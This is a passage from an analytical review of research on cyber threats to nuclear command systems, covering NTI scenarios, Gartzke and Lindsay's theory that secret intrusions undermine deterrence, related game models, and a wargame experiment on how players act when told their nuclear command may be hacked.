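They add that a false but credible claim to have planted such code could have the same effect. The adversary would then need only a reputation for being able to access the weapons. Even if the owner searched and found no code, that would not prove there was none.

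The fourth scenario is a theft. The security systems fail at a base that stores American nuclear weapons in a European country going through political unrest. Weeks later, staff discover that at least one weapon is missing. The base commanders knew about the failure but not that anyone had exploited it, and leaders now have to ask who has the weapon and whether that person can use it.

The example behind the theft scenario is the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016. Somebody cut the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons, and the Turkish authorities detained the base's commander. No weapon went missing, and Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer mention no hacking in that incident. In their scenario, cyber operations would only help thieves steal a weapon. They thought this more credible than an intruder launching a weapon by sending a false order, though they warned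 that the risk of a false order might grow.

### Why the group wanted more time

The study group's central conclusion was that technical security measures are necessary but cannot provide enough confidence on their own. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer started from a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, which found no technical approach that would fully protect American military systems against a determined adversary. They then listed points of entry that a defender does not control. The Pentagon keeps adding digital parts to old weapons, many of them made outside its secure facilities. Nuclear forces depend on the civilian electricity grid. Insiders can let malware in on purpose or by accident.

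Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also argue that "no plausible improvements" in security would let leaders ignore the possibility that an intruder had faked a warning. Even if engineers halved the chance of this happening, a president who saw incoming missiles on a screen would still have to ask whether they were real. The two therefore advised the government to assume that its systems may already be compromised, and to choose policies that would be safe even if they were.

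The obvious way to guard against a false warning is to wait and see whether missiles arrive. But the United States kept nearly 1,000 weapons ready to launch within minutes, and its land-based missiles must launch quickly to escape an incoming strike. The group wanted the military to find ways to give the president more time to decide without losing the ability to retaliate, possibly by taking some weapons off high alert.

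The group was divided over a proposed policy called "decide under attack" and left the question open. Under this policy, a president who received warning of an attack could order a retaliation that would go ahead after a fixed period, such as ten hours, perhaps only if other evidence had confirmed the attack by then. Supporters said this would let a president cancel the order after a false alarm, and would deter an enemy because retaliation would follow even if the president were dead. Opponents feared that presidents would find it easier to give a delayed order, that cancelling it might not work, and that another country might attack if it heard about the order. Some also disliked the idea of a nuclear strike going ahead without a person making the final decision.

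Compromise complicates the argument for delay. A government that doubts a warning has a reason to wait, but if it doubts its own forces it has a reason not to, because an order that would get through now might not get through in ten hours. An intruder able to block messages might also block the order's cancellation. Extra time therefore helps only a government that trusts its weapons and communications to last, and the group recommended making both more likely to survive an attack.

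It also proposed international norms against cyber operations on nuclear systems, while admitting that compliance would be hard to verify. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer thought such a norm would be useful even if terrorists ignored it. If states had promised not to attack nuclear systems, a government that was attacked could more readily assume that no state was responsible, and so avoid escalating. But that assumption would also protect a state that broke its promise.

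### How much weight the studies can bear

All three studies rely mainly on public information and can easily repeat errors from earlier publications. Futter repeats the disputed training-tape story about the 1979 false alarm and dates the alarm to October instead of November. Unal and Lewis say an Obama administration report found that hackers could reach Minuteman silos, but they cite Bruce Blair's op-ed. They also report that hackers broke into German Patriot missiles in Turkey in 2015, citing two articles from technology news sites. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that NORAD recognised the 1980 alarm as false minutes before the president would have had to order a strike, a much closer call than the Senate investigation described.

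The studies also come from a small circle. Futter belonged to the NTI group and had thanked Des Browne in his own paper. Unal and Lewis thanked colleagues at UNIDIR for their comments, and UNIDIR's *The Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* (2021) lists Futter and Unal in its acknowledgements. This is not improper, since few people work on the subject, but the agreement among these studies counts for less than agreement among separate teams would.

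None of the study groups estimated how likely an attack is to succeed. Unal and Lewis call attempts on nuclear weapons systems relatively likely, but concede that the probabilities are hard to quantify and suggest describing threat levels in words instead. They also treat all thirteen points of attack alike, reasoning that any one of them might compromise a whole system, but a defender with a limited budget would need to know which to fix first. They call for at least 18 scenarios to cover an attacker and a defender among the nine nuclear-armed countries, though there are 72 possible pairs if any of the nine could attack any other.

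NTI chose the scenarios with the worst consequences, then checked that each was plausible. That is a reasonable way to find out what to guard against, but a chain of plausible steps can still be very unlikely. NTI's false-warning scenario needs a crisis, an intruder with access, fake data good enough to pass the cross-checks, and a president who acts before anyone exposes the fake. If, for illustration, each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. But they are not independent, since a crisis gives people more reason to attack and makes a warning easier to believe. The true probability could be higher or lower, and we can't tell which from the studies.

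The studies are mostly about the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain, because those governments publish more. Unal and Lewis say their account of command systems relies mainly on American information, and NTI left other countries to a later phase. Some of those other countries' systems might contain too little digital equipment for cyber attacks to matter much.

All the authors agree that suspicion would change what leaders do, but the evidence for this claim is the weakest. None of them tested this prediction about human behaviour. Unal and Lewis suggested that future researchers interview officials about how much they had trusted their nuclear systems when making decisions.

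### What officials and sceptics reply

American officials have generally said that the nuclear command system is sound. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said in 2013 that American nuclear weapons and their command systems had no significant vulnerability that worried him, though in another interview, which Futter quotes, he said that "we don't know what we don't know". The government's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* called the command system "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could at best be true on the day somebody checked.

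One argument for confidence is that engineers keep the most sensitive networks physically separate from the internet, a practice called air-gapping. In a 2020 study, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged the networks involved in nuclear operations to be almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, while noting that technical experts agree perfect security is impossible. Stuxnet's makers got past an air gap, probably with an infected USB drive that an employee carried in. Unal and Lewis also mention researchers who in 2016 used the sound of a cooling fan to get data out of an isolated computer, though this falls far short of taking control of a missile force. But submarines have to come into port for maintenance, when an outsider's equipment may reach their computers.

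Officials also cite the age of the equipment as a protection. Kehler told Congress that much of the command system consisted of old point-to-point wiring, which is very hard for an outsider to attack. A former British official told Futter that the British firing chain was safe "precisely because it is so outdated". This argument seems good for as long as the old equipment lasts, but *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes how digital code and networks are replacing it. Futter called modernisation a double-edged sword, because faster and more capable systems also give attackers more ways in.

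Redundancy, the third defence, works well against accidents, and Unal and Lewis recommend more of it. It works less well against an attacker who has corrupted something all the channels share, such as a common make of chip, so the NTI group also asked for diversity, with different components from different suppliers and some that are not digital.

These replies suggest that a successful attack would be difficult, which none of the three studies denies, but they do less to answer the argument about doubt. Outside critics argue from accidents and analogies, and they cannot check the classified tests that officials rely on when they vouch for the system. A president in a crisis would have better information than either group, but would still have to decide how far to trust officials who had found nothing wrong.

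### From talks with Russia to reviews of AI

NTI took its findings to Moscow in 2019 and then organised a series of talks between American and Russian experts who were not in government. According to NTI's *U.S.-Russia Cyber-Nuclear Weapons Dialogue*, it did so jointly with a Russian research institute, the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies. The experts met online in 2020 and 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) contains their proposals. The first was that the two countries should not interfere with each other's nuclear weapons, warning sensors or command systems. The other five, in NTI's summary, were to:

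- separate conventional from nuclear systems where possible;
- keep improving cybersecurity, including through "fail-safe" reviews that each country would carry out alone;
- share more information and communicate more at times of tension;
- require the same level of approval for a cyber operation that could disrupt another country's deterrent as for using nuclear weapons;
- stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks.

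Longer decision time, which was prominent in 2018, is not among the six proposals. The approval rule is the most original. In the United States, only the president could authorise the operation, so a junior officer or an intelligence agency could not start a nuclear crisis by exploring the wrong network. Neither side could check that the other was following the rule, but each would gain something by adopting it alone.

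A more basic obstacle to the non-interference proposal is that, as Lindsay points out, adversaries have good reasons to get into each other's command systems, for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce in war. Political conditions have also worsened. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It says that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, but that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other kinds.

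NTI has concentrated on one measure a country can take alone, the fail-safe review. This is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear systems, meant to make them as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI.

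Williams argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology well enough to approve it. Most of the debate has concerned keeping a human "in the loop" for launch decisions. She thinks this is not enough, because AI can also shape the intelligence, the interpretation of warnings and the options that the decision-maker receives. If AI also speeds up events so much that people must rely on it to keep up, their control may be only formal. She also says that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators lack knowledge of advanced AI.

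Scharre and Depp (2026) see less urgency, saying in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" for now. But Williams's argument does not depend on AI controlling launches, because an intelligence assessment that an AI system helped to write can influence a nuclear decision even if the command system contains no AI.

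Her definition of a fail-safe review covers only accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised use. These all belong to the "never" half of the always/never requirement, and correspond to what Futter called enabling attacks. Reviewers who kept strictly to that definition could miss a disabling attack, in which an adversary tampers with an AI component so that the force fails to carry out a valid order from its own government.

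## The theory of thermonuclear cyberwar: why secret access undermines deterrence

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, *Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2017) argues that secretly disabling an enemy's missiles would make nuclear war more likely, even if the attacker felt safer. The enemy would go on acting as though its missiles worked, and the attacker could not tell it otherwise without giving up the advantage.

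Gartzke and Lindsay mostly side with the sceptics in a long debate over the dangers of hacking. Some scholars think it gives weak states and terrorists a new way to cause mass destruction, while sceptics think that the people able to do serious damage see little benefit in it. Gartzke and Lindsay think cyber operations matter mainly for what they add to other kinds of power, which is why they worry about the rare case where that power is nuclear.

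### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

The theory of thermonuclear cyberwar starts from the bargaining model of war, a standard idea in political science. Because war is destructive, two states that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling on roughly those terms without fighting. When they disagree about how it would end, they may find no terms that both will accept.

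Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Both think the first state has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 50 from fighting (60 minus its costs) and its rival expects 30 (40 minus its costs). Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as war would. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. Now suppose the rival thinks the first state has only a 30% chance of winning. The rival expects 60 from fighting and will give up no more than 40, but the first state still demands at least 50, so no division satisfies both.

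States could avoid war by telling each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither fully believes the other. War then shows who was right about their relative strength. Gartzke and Lindsay think of successful deterrence as a way of showing an opponent the same thing before the fighting starts.

### Weapons to display and weapons to hide

Most weapons become less useful once an enemy understands them, because the enemy can prepare a defence. Long-range nuclear missiles are an exception, because even an enemy who knows a great deal about them cannot count on stopping them all, and a single one could destroy a capital city. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, yet it drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay contrast this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which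 the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet told anyone, so the machine cannot deter a rogue American commander.

This openness has limits, because mobile launchers are hard to track and missile defences make it less certain how many warheads would arrive. Still, Gartzke and Lindsay think each superpower knew enough about the other's arsenal to see that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

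Revealing an ordinary military plan can ruin it. Japan might have won concessions in 1941 by telling the United States about its planned attack on Pearl Harbor, but the United States could not have credibly promised to ignore the warning and leave its fleet in place. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the military commitment problem, in which a state may have to hide the strength that would persuade its opponent to settle.

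Cyber capabilities have the problem in an extreme form, known as the cyber commitment problem. A state cannot prove it has such a capability without telling its opponent enough to remove it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the weaknesses it used within weeks of its discovery. Criminals and governments pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker, but it is worth almost nothing once the flaw is public. A vague threat would give nothing away, but the opponent could not tell it from a bluff.

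A state can threaten to use nuclear weapons without making them less effective, but it gains more from using a cyber capability than from threatening to use it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* examines what happens when both are involved in the same crisis. *Cyber Deception versus Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a later book chapter, treats this as an extreme case of a wider conflict between deception and deterrence, which needs openness.

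After secretly breaking into an enemy's nuclear command system, a state sees no need to back down, and the enemy feels free to escalate further than it would if it knew about the intrusion. Allies can make this worse, because a country that relies on another's nuclear protection may provoke its neighbours without knowing that the protection has failed.

A state that understood all this might still choose to break in. If deterrence failed for some other reason, an enemy that could not fire back would do far less damage, and a hacking operation costs much less than a nuclear war. Gartzke and Lindsay think states will find such an operation irresistible if they believe they can keep it hidden. The stronger state then faces a dilemma, because the hack that would limit the damage if deterrence failed also makes that failure more likely.

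### A worked example

Suppose a state could take something worth 10 to it by force, but would lose 100 if the target retaliated with nuclear weapons. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. If the state puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, its expected gain from attacking is 10 − 100*p*. The target's threat therefore deters the state only if the state believes *p* is at least 10%.

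The target believes its forces would work with probability 0.9. It reasons that the attacker would be accepting an expected loss of 90 to gain 10 and must be bluffing, so it refuses to concede. But the attacker has been inside the target's command system and knows that the true probability is 0.05. It expects to lose 5 and gain 10, so it also refuses to back down, and both sides are choosing sensibly given what they know.

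Both sides would benefit from a deal. If the target knew the true figure, it would see that its threat was nearly empty and would probably concede, giving the attacker its 10 without risk. But the attacker can prove the figure only by revealing how it got in. The target would then close that route, and its forces would return to 0.9, which is enough to deter the attacker.

In practice the target would suspect something. Let *q* be the probability it gives to a compromise of this kind. It now estimates the chance that its forces would work as

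0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.05 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.85*q*.

This falls below 10% only when *q* is more than 0.8 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.94. A target that thinks a compromise is as likely as not still gives its forces a 47.5% chance of working, nearly five times what deterrence requires. Gartzke and Lindsay reach a similar view without numbers. They expect nuclear states to realise gradually that someone may have got into their systems, and they think the worry may make those states more careful. But they expect a state whose deterrent is compromised to keep underestimating the problem.

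A shrewd target would notice that this calculation is flawed, because the attacker acts on what it knows, not on the target's average. If it has not compromised the forces, it sees 0.9 and stays away. If it has, it sees 0.05 and attacks. For the target, then, *q* is also the chance that refusing to concede will bring an attack. If the target would lose 100 in an attack and 10 by conceding, it should concede once *q* passes 10%. Leaders who ask whether their weapons would probably work will hold out until they are almost sure of a compromise, while those who ask whether the enemy might know something they don't will give way much sooner. Gartzke and Lindsay do not separate these two questions, though the size of the danger depends heavily on which one leaders ask.

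The result also depends on how bad retaliation would be. If the attacker would lose 1,000, a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it, so forces that still had a 5% chance of working would deter it too. An intruder would therefore have to disable a large arsenal almost completely, but might need to do less against a country with a handful of missiles.

### Six outcomes

Gartzke and Lindsay sort nuclear crises by whether the attacker has compromised the target's command system, whether the target has detected a compromise, and, if so, whether it has mitigated (repaired) the problem. They have in mind a brinkmanship crisis, in which each side raises the risk of a war that neither wants, hoping the other will back down.

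| | Not compromised | Compromised |
|---|---|---|
| **Not detected** | Deterrence | War |
| **Detected but not mitigated** | Bluff (or use-or-lose) | Coercion (or use-or-lose) |
| **Detected and mitigated** | Spiral | Spiral |

A target can "detect" a compromise that does not exist, either because of a false alarm or because the adversary staged an intrusion to frighten it, so the left-hand column also has entries for detection.

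In *deterrence*, the normal state of affairs, both sides rate the target's forces at 0.9 and neither attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay thought this might describe the Cold War, and perhaps the United States and Russia in 2016, because each side defended its networks well enough to make an intrusion risky, though CANOPY WING made them less confident.

The case in the worked example, where the attacker has got in and the target has not noticed, is labelled *War*. The label overstates the claim, which is that war becomes more likely when the two sides disagree about the balance of power.

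*Coercion* becomes possible when the target finds the intrusion but cannot repair it in time. Both sides now know the figure is 0.05, and the target may concede. The attacker must act quickly, for instance by visibly mobilising troops, because its advantage ends when the target repairs its systems. The target may then go back on whatever it agreed to.

In a *bluff*, the target thinks its forces have a 0.05 chance of working when the real chance is 0.9, so it gives up something the attacker would not have fought for.

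A target in either of these positions might fire its weapons instead of conceding. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this use-or-lose pressure to be strongest when the target has found only part of the intrusion and does not realise it has already lost the weapons it hopes to use. An attacker who fears this reaction has a reason to strike first.

A *spiral* follows when the target finds the problem and repairs it. Both sides are back at 0.9, but deterrence may not be fully restored, because the target has learned that its opponent was preparing to disarm it and will be more suspicious for the rest of this crisis and in later ones. This can happen even if nobody broke in. Coercion and bluffing can also turn into spirals once the temporary advantage is gone.

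Gartzke and Lindsay derived the six outcomes by reasoning about incentives and did not test them against past crises. They treat each question as yes-or-no, but a real intruder might reach only some submarines, and a real defender might find only half of the malicious code. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* starts from this gap and uses the network's design to explain which attacks are destabilising. It considers how centralised and complex the network is, what it depends on, whether it shares equipment with ordinary forces or civilians, and how it behaves as parts fail. These features affect an attacker's chance of getting in and the damage the attacker could do once inside.

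Gartzke and Lindsay used the table to judge which rivalries are most dangerous. They worried most about a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side could probably hack in unnoticed, and the weaker one might go to the brink of war believing that its weapons worked. They thought the United States and China were also at risk, though China would be more likely to notice an intrusion. In their view, American skill at hacking protects the United States from intrusion but makes its crises with weaker countries more dangerous.

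Poor detection therefore endangers both sides. A target that notices an intrusion is no longer in the worst cell of the table, but it may move to one where it feels pressure to fire early. Other scholars have focused on that pressure.

### Attacks that the victim notices

Cimbala (2018), a political scientist at Penn State, is more worried about a government that knows it has been hacked. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, he lists what leaders need to end a nuclear crisis without war: clear signals between the two sides, enough time, a way for each to retreat without humiliation, and an accurate picture of the other's intentions and strength. He argues that cyber attacks can damage all four.

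Time matters most for use-or-lose pressure. A government that sees false information spreading through its command system will fear losing its military options, and Cimbala expects its panic to be "enormous". Leaders short of time also tend to seize the first acceptable plan. Throughout the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers kept recommending an air strike and invasion. Cimbala thinks Kennedy might well have chosen that plan with less time for debate.

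Predelegation adds a danger if an intruder cuts communications. A commander may wrongly believe that the conditions for a launch are met, and the leaders may not know about the mistake or be able to correct it. In Cimbala's Cold War example, the officers of an American submarine that came under attack while out of contact might have decided together to launch because nobody had told them not to.

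The fear of losing one's weapons does not by itself make firing them sensible. Suppose a target's command system is failing. If it fires now, it destroys some of the enemy's missiles and suffers a loss of 80 in the war that follows. If it waits, its loss is 100 if the enemy strikes and zero if the enemy does not. Firing is the better choice only if the target puts the chance of an enemy strike above 80%. These numbers are again invented, but the threshold will be high whenever firing first reduces the loss only slightly, as it would against an enemy with many protected missiles. Use-or-lose pressure therefore also requires the target to believe that war is close to inevitable. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Cimbala quotes, made the related point that because the only rational reason to start an all-out nuclear war might be to get in first, a great deal depends on what each side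 thinks the other is about to do.

A government that finds an intruder in its launch network may take this as preparation for a strike. Intrusions also make leaders less willing to excuse an accident. At the tensest point of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev later told Kennedy that Soviet air defences might have taken it for a bomber. Moscow gave the Americans the benefit of the doubt, which would have been harder if its engineers had just found American code in their radar network.

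Gartzke and Lindsay accept that use-or-lose pressure exists but doubt that it is the usual reaction. A government that discovers it has been hacked learns that it is weaker than it thought, and may compromise. Lindsay later argued that theories built on panic need an extra assumption to explain why a government that loses confidence in its forces would escalate, when it could just as easily end the crisis. The historical record gives his caution some support. He counts hundreds and perhaps thousands of false alarms in nuclear command systems, none of which led to a launch. But very few of them happened in a crisis, and hackers are not publicly known to have caused any of them.

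Cimbala's reviewers also objected that a government trying to end a crisis without a war would not hack its opponent's command system in the middle of it, so cyber attacks were more likely to accompany a first strike than to precede one. Cimbala accepts this logic but says that a government might still hack its opponent to get better terms. Disrupting an enemy's missile launches could improve the attacker's missile defences and make the enemy doubt its own weapons.

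That reply runs into the cyber commitment problem. The enemy will not doubt its weapons unless it learns that someone may have tampered with them, and then it can look for the cause. The tactic fits Gartzke and Lindsay's coercion and bluff outcomes, where the advantage is brief and the target might fire early.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests that the effect of hacking on stability depends on timing. In ordinary times, hacking gives leaders a non-lethal option that is less threatening than a missile or a warship, which can keep a dispute from getting worse. In an acute crisis, it gives them more chances to provoke and misread each other, and each side's moves can prompt further moves by the other until leaders have few choices left. The same intrusion could have both effects if an agency plants code in peacetime as a cautious alternative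 to force and the other side finds it several years later, at the height of a crisis.

### How sure could the attacker be?

In his 2019 paper Lindsay listed 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear war or make one worse, and judged how plausible each was. He rated only four as clearly plausible:

- the cyber commitment problem;
- the "fog of cyberwar", in which leaders who know they are under cyber attack make bad decisions because they cannot trust their information;
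- the "damage limitation window", in which a state strikes the enemy's nuclear forces while its own command system can still direct the attack;
- "foiled prevention", in which a state discovers that someone has tried to sabotage its weapons programme, which makes later crises more dangerous.

He rated use-or-lose as merely possible. He dismissed two popular scenarios: a surprise peacetime attack by a state confident it had disabled its enemy, and retaliation against the wrong country after a cyber attack.

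Of the 21, only the cyber commitment problem involves no error or emotion on either side, and Lindsay considers it the most dangerous for that reason. Calm leaders who gathered more information could avoid most of the others, but a hidden compromise could lead to war even if leaders on both sides stayed calm.

But he also stresses that such operations are difficult, which weakens the theory at an important point. Engineers can test a nuclear warhead design or simulate it with precise models, while nearly every cyber operation needs custom work for its target. The target also changes once fighting begins, because the enemy repairs damage and switches to communication methods it has saved for wartime. An attacker who gained access last year may not know whether it will still work tomorrow.

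The worked example assumed that the attacker *knew* its sabotage had cut the chance of retaliation to 0.05. If it believes this only with probability *c*, it estimates the chance of retaliation at 0.9 − 0.85*c*. It must then be more than about 94% sure that its sabotage will work for an attack to be worthwhile. An attacker who is only fairly confident should still be deterred, even if it has disabled everything.

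This makes the theory's central case rarer but does not rule it out, because people often overestimate their chances in war. In another of Lindsay's 21 mechanisms, which he calls counterforce overconfidence, an attacker thinks a cyber attack has worked better than it has. The attacker then starts a war expecting little retaliation and suffers a great deal.

### Networks that serve ordinary and nuclear forces

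The danger can also arise when nobody intends to target a nuclear force. Many countries use the same satellites, radars or communication links for their conventional and nuclear forces. An enemy fighting a conventional war has good reason to attack these systems because they help direct aircraft, ships and troops, but the victim may interpret this as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

Lindsay calls this conventional entanglement and cites the nuclear policy analyst James Acton, who argued in 2018 that vulnerable command systems raise the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. In Lindsay's summary, the victim might think the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, fear losing the ability to use its own weapons, or fear losing the chance to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they fire.

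Entanglement differs from the cyber commitment problem in that the victim knows about the attack but misreads its purpose. More transparency about nuclear arsenals would not help much, since the two sides may agree on how many missiles each has and still disagree about why a satellite has stopped transmitting. The attacker might not know that the system it attacked carried nuclear messages.

Lindsay rates entanglement as possible, one level below the commitment problem, because several further things have to go wrong before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. But entanglement requires only a conventional war between nuclear powers and a shared system that one of them can disrupt. It does not require an unusually skilful intruder, so doubts about whether anyone could secretly disable a whole arsenal do not apply.

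### When a state can afford to reveal a secret

If hiding an advantage causes the trouble, a state might do better to disclose some of it. Gartzke and Lindsay write that during the Cold War the United States found ways to let the Soviet Union know that American forces could sink missile submarines, hit mobile missiles and carry out some kinds of electronic warfare, without giving away the details the Soviets would have needed to respond. This gave both sides a clearer idea of American strength. Gartzke and Lindsay cite Austin Long and Brendan Green's study of American counterforce efforts in the period, and focus on why hacking is harder to reveal in this way.

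The difference lies partly in how long the victim needs to fix the problem. A navy that learns its submarines are being followed cannot make them quieter in a week, so the side following them can hint at its success and keep most of the advantage. An engineer who learns of a software flaw may be able to fix it in an afternoon. Proof of a computer intrusion also usually shows the victim where to look, whereas a navy can prove it has found a submarine by surfacing beside it, which reveals little about how it did so.

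Some cyber capabilities are less fragile. Gartzke and Lindsay mention wirelessly activated implants in hardware that is hard to reach, which a victim might be unable to remove during a crisis. They compare ransomware, where a criminal locks a company's files and demands payment to release them. The victim knows about the attack but may pay anyway, because paying costs less than repairing the damage. A state known for its hacking skill may also discourage challenges without naming any particular capability. The severity of the cyber commitment problem therefore varies, depending on whether the repair would take longer than the crisis.

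If a state could reveal a lasting compromise of its rival's systems, the worked example would end in a concession instead of a war. But the disclosure would also show every other nuclear power that such a compromise was possible, and leave a humiliated government wondering what else was in its systems.

### A formal game

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, put the argument into mathematical form in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. They start with the game of chicken, a classical model of nuclear deterrence, and add uncertainty about whether one or both players have a "left-of-launch" cyber capability, meaning a way to stop missiles before they take off. They describe their model as a first step towards fuller models of cross-domain deterrence, which Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain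 Deterrence*, define as using threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another. One example is threatening to answer a cyber attack with economic sanctions.

In a simplified version of such a game, using the earlier numbers, which are not the laboratory's, two states choose at the same moment whether to stand firm or give way. If only one stands firm, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both give way, nothing changes. If both stand firm, each loses 100 in a war. Standing firm is the better choice when the chance that the other side will do the same is below 10%. In one equilibrium, each state stands firm 10% of the time, so they go to war in 1% of crises.

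Now suppose the first state has a secret capability that cuts its expected loss in a war from 100 to 5. It does better by standing firm whatever its opponent does, so it always stands firm. Its opponent doesn't know about the capability, so it still stands firm 10% of the time. The two states now go to war in 10% of crises, ten times as often as before.

In this game, a hidden capability raises the risk of war only when the opponent underestimates the chance that it exists. An opponent that puts the chance above 10% always gives way. If the opponent knows the chance is lower, there is an equilibrium in which states without the capability stand firm less often, and the overall rate of collisions stays at 1%.

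The worked example, in which the target decided first and the attacker then chose whether to attack, was less reassuring. A target that correctly estimated an 8% chance of compromise would still refuse to concede, and would be attacked 8% of the time. So the order of moves determines whether an accurate suspicion removes the danger or only limits it. Real crises have no fixed order of moves, and both versions assume that leaders can estimate the probability that someone has disabled their weapons.

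Schneider and colleagues write that scholars largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives to use nuclear weapons, but cannot yet say which routes to instability are more likely or how leaders would think about the problem in a crisis. The danger Gartzke and Lindsay describe, a hidden compromise, arises when leaders are too confident in their weapons, whereas use-or-lose pressure arises when leaders have lost that confidence and expect a war. Theory cannot settle how people would react to being told that their weapons might not work, so Schneider and colleagues put players in that position in a wargame.

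## Wargame experiments: how people behave when told their nuclear command may be hacked

Between May 2018 and May 2020, Schneider and colleagues put 580 players, in 115 teams, through the same fictional nuclear crisis. They held the sessions at naval colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, with the last one online. In a wargame like this, players act as decision-makers, are given a situation and write down what they would do. There is no public record of leaders making nuclear decisions while knowing that hackers could disable their weapons, so wargames like this are the closest available substitute.

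Most wargames change from one sitting to the next, which makes their results hard to compare. In this one, every team faced the same crisis, and the organisers randomly varied only what each team knew about hacking. This let them compare three predictions. The first was that fear of being hacked pushes governments to use nuclear weapons early. Ashton Carter, later an American secretary of defense, warned in a 1987 book that worried superpowers might seriously consider striking first. The second was that uncertainty makes leaders careful. The third was that the danger comes from leaders' overconfidence in their own hacking, which tempts them to attack the other side's nuclear forces.

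### The crisis and the four conditions

Each team had four to six players, who acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State and took roles such as head of state and minister of defense. Its rival, Other State, had an equally strong economy, army and nuclear arsenal.

In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, and declares the region its own. It says it will defend its territory by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, Other State invades Our State and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and ticked its choices on a list of sixteen actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. The players then filled in individual surveys. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

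Every team also received two handouts, one on whether it had an exploit (a way to hack Other State's nuclear command) and one on whether its own nuclear command had a vulnerability (a weakness Other State could use). The exploit had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time. It was fairly covert, though Other State might eventually work out who was responsible. Nobody knew how long the access would last.

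The vulnerability handout had nearly the same wording, with the two states' roles reversed. According to intelligence reports, Other State had such access to Our State's nuclear command and thought an attack would probably succeed. It was "unclear how to mitigate" the weakness. Teams that lacked the exploit, the vulnerability or both received handouts that plainly ruled out whichever they lacked. Some teams had only the exploit, some only the vulnerability, some both, and a control group had neither.

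### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, and a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second scenario 85% of teams launched air attacks and 81% went on nuclear alert, but only 9% used nuclear weapons.

| Condition | Teams (scenario 1, scenario 2) | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Hacked enemy nuclear command, scenario 1 | Hacked enemy nuclear command, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
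|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 27, 24 | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30, 26 | 38% | about half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 30, 23 | 28% | no exploit | just over 30%, with the control group | 0% |
| Neither (control) | 28, 24 | 28% | no exploit | just over 30%, with the vulnerability-only group | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had the exploit. Based on the percentages, these were about five of the 24 teams with only the exploit and three of the 26 with both the exploit and the vulnerability. In the second scenario, almost 90% of teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, which implies that about 70% of the others did. Teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert.

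With groups this small, some of the differences could be luck. If the exploit had no effect and eight of the 97 teams in the second scenario would have used nuclear weapons anyway, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams with an exploit is about 0.4%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the exploit mattered. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable, because one team in each group deciding differently would have closed it. A gap in nuclear alerts as large as the one in the first scenario would appear by chance about one time in five. These estimates treat the teams as independent, although teams at the same sitting often came from the same institution.

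### Plans to disarm the other side

In the first scenario, teams that had both the exploit and the vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams that had only the exploit. Some of their players said the vulnerability had held them back. This caution had disappeared by the second scenario. One team wrote that it had to assume its own system was compromised, so it would hack Other State's system to buy time.

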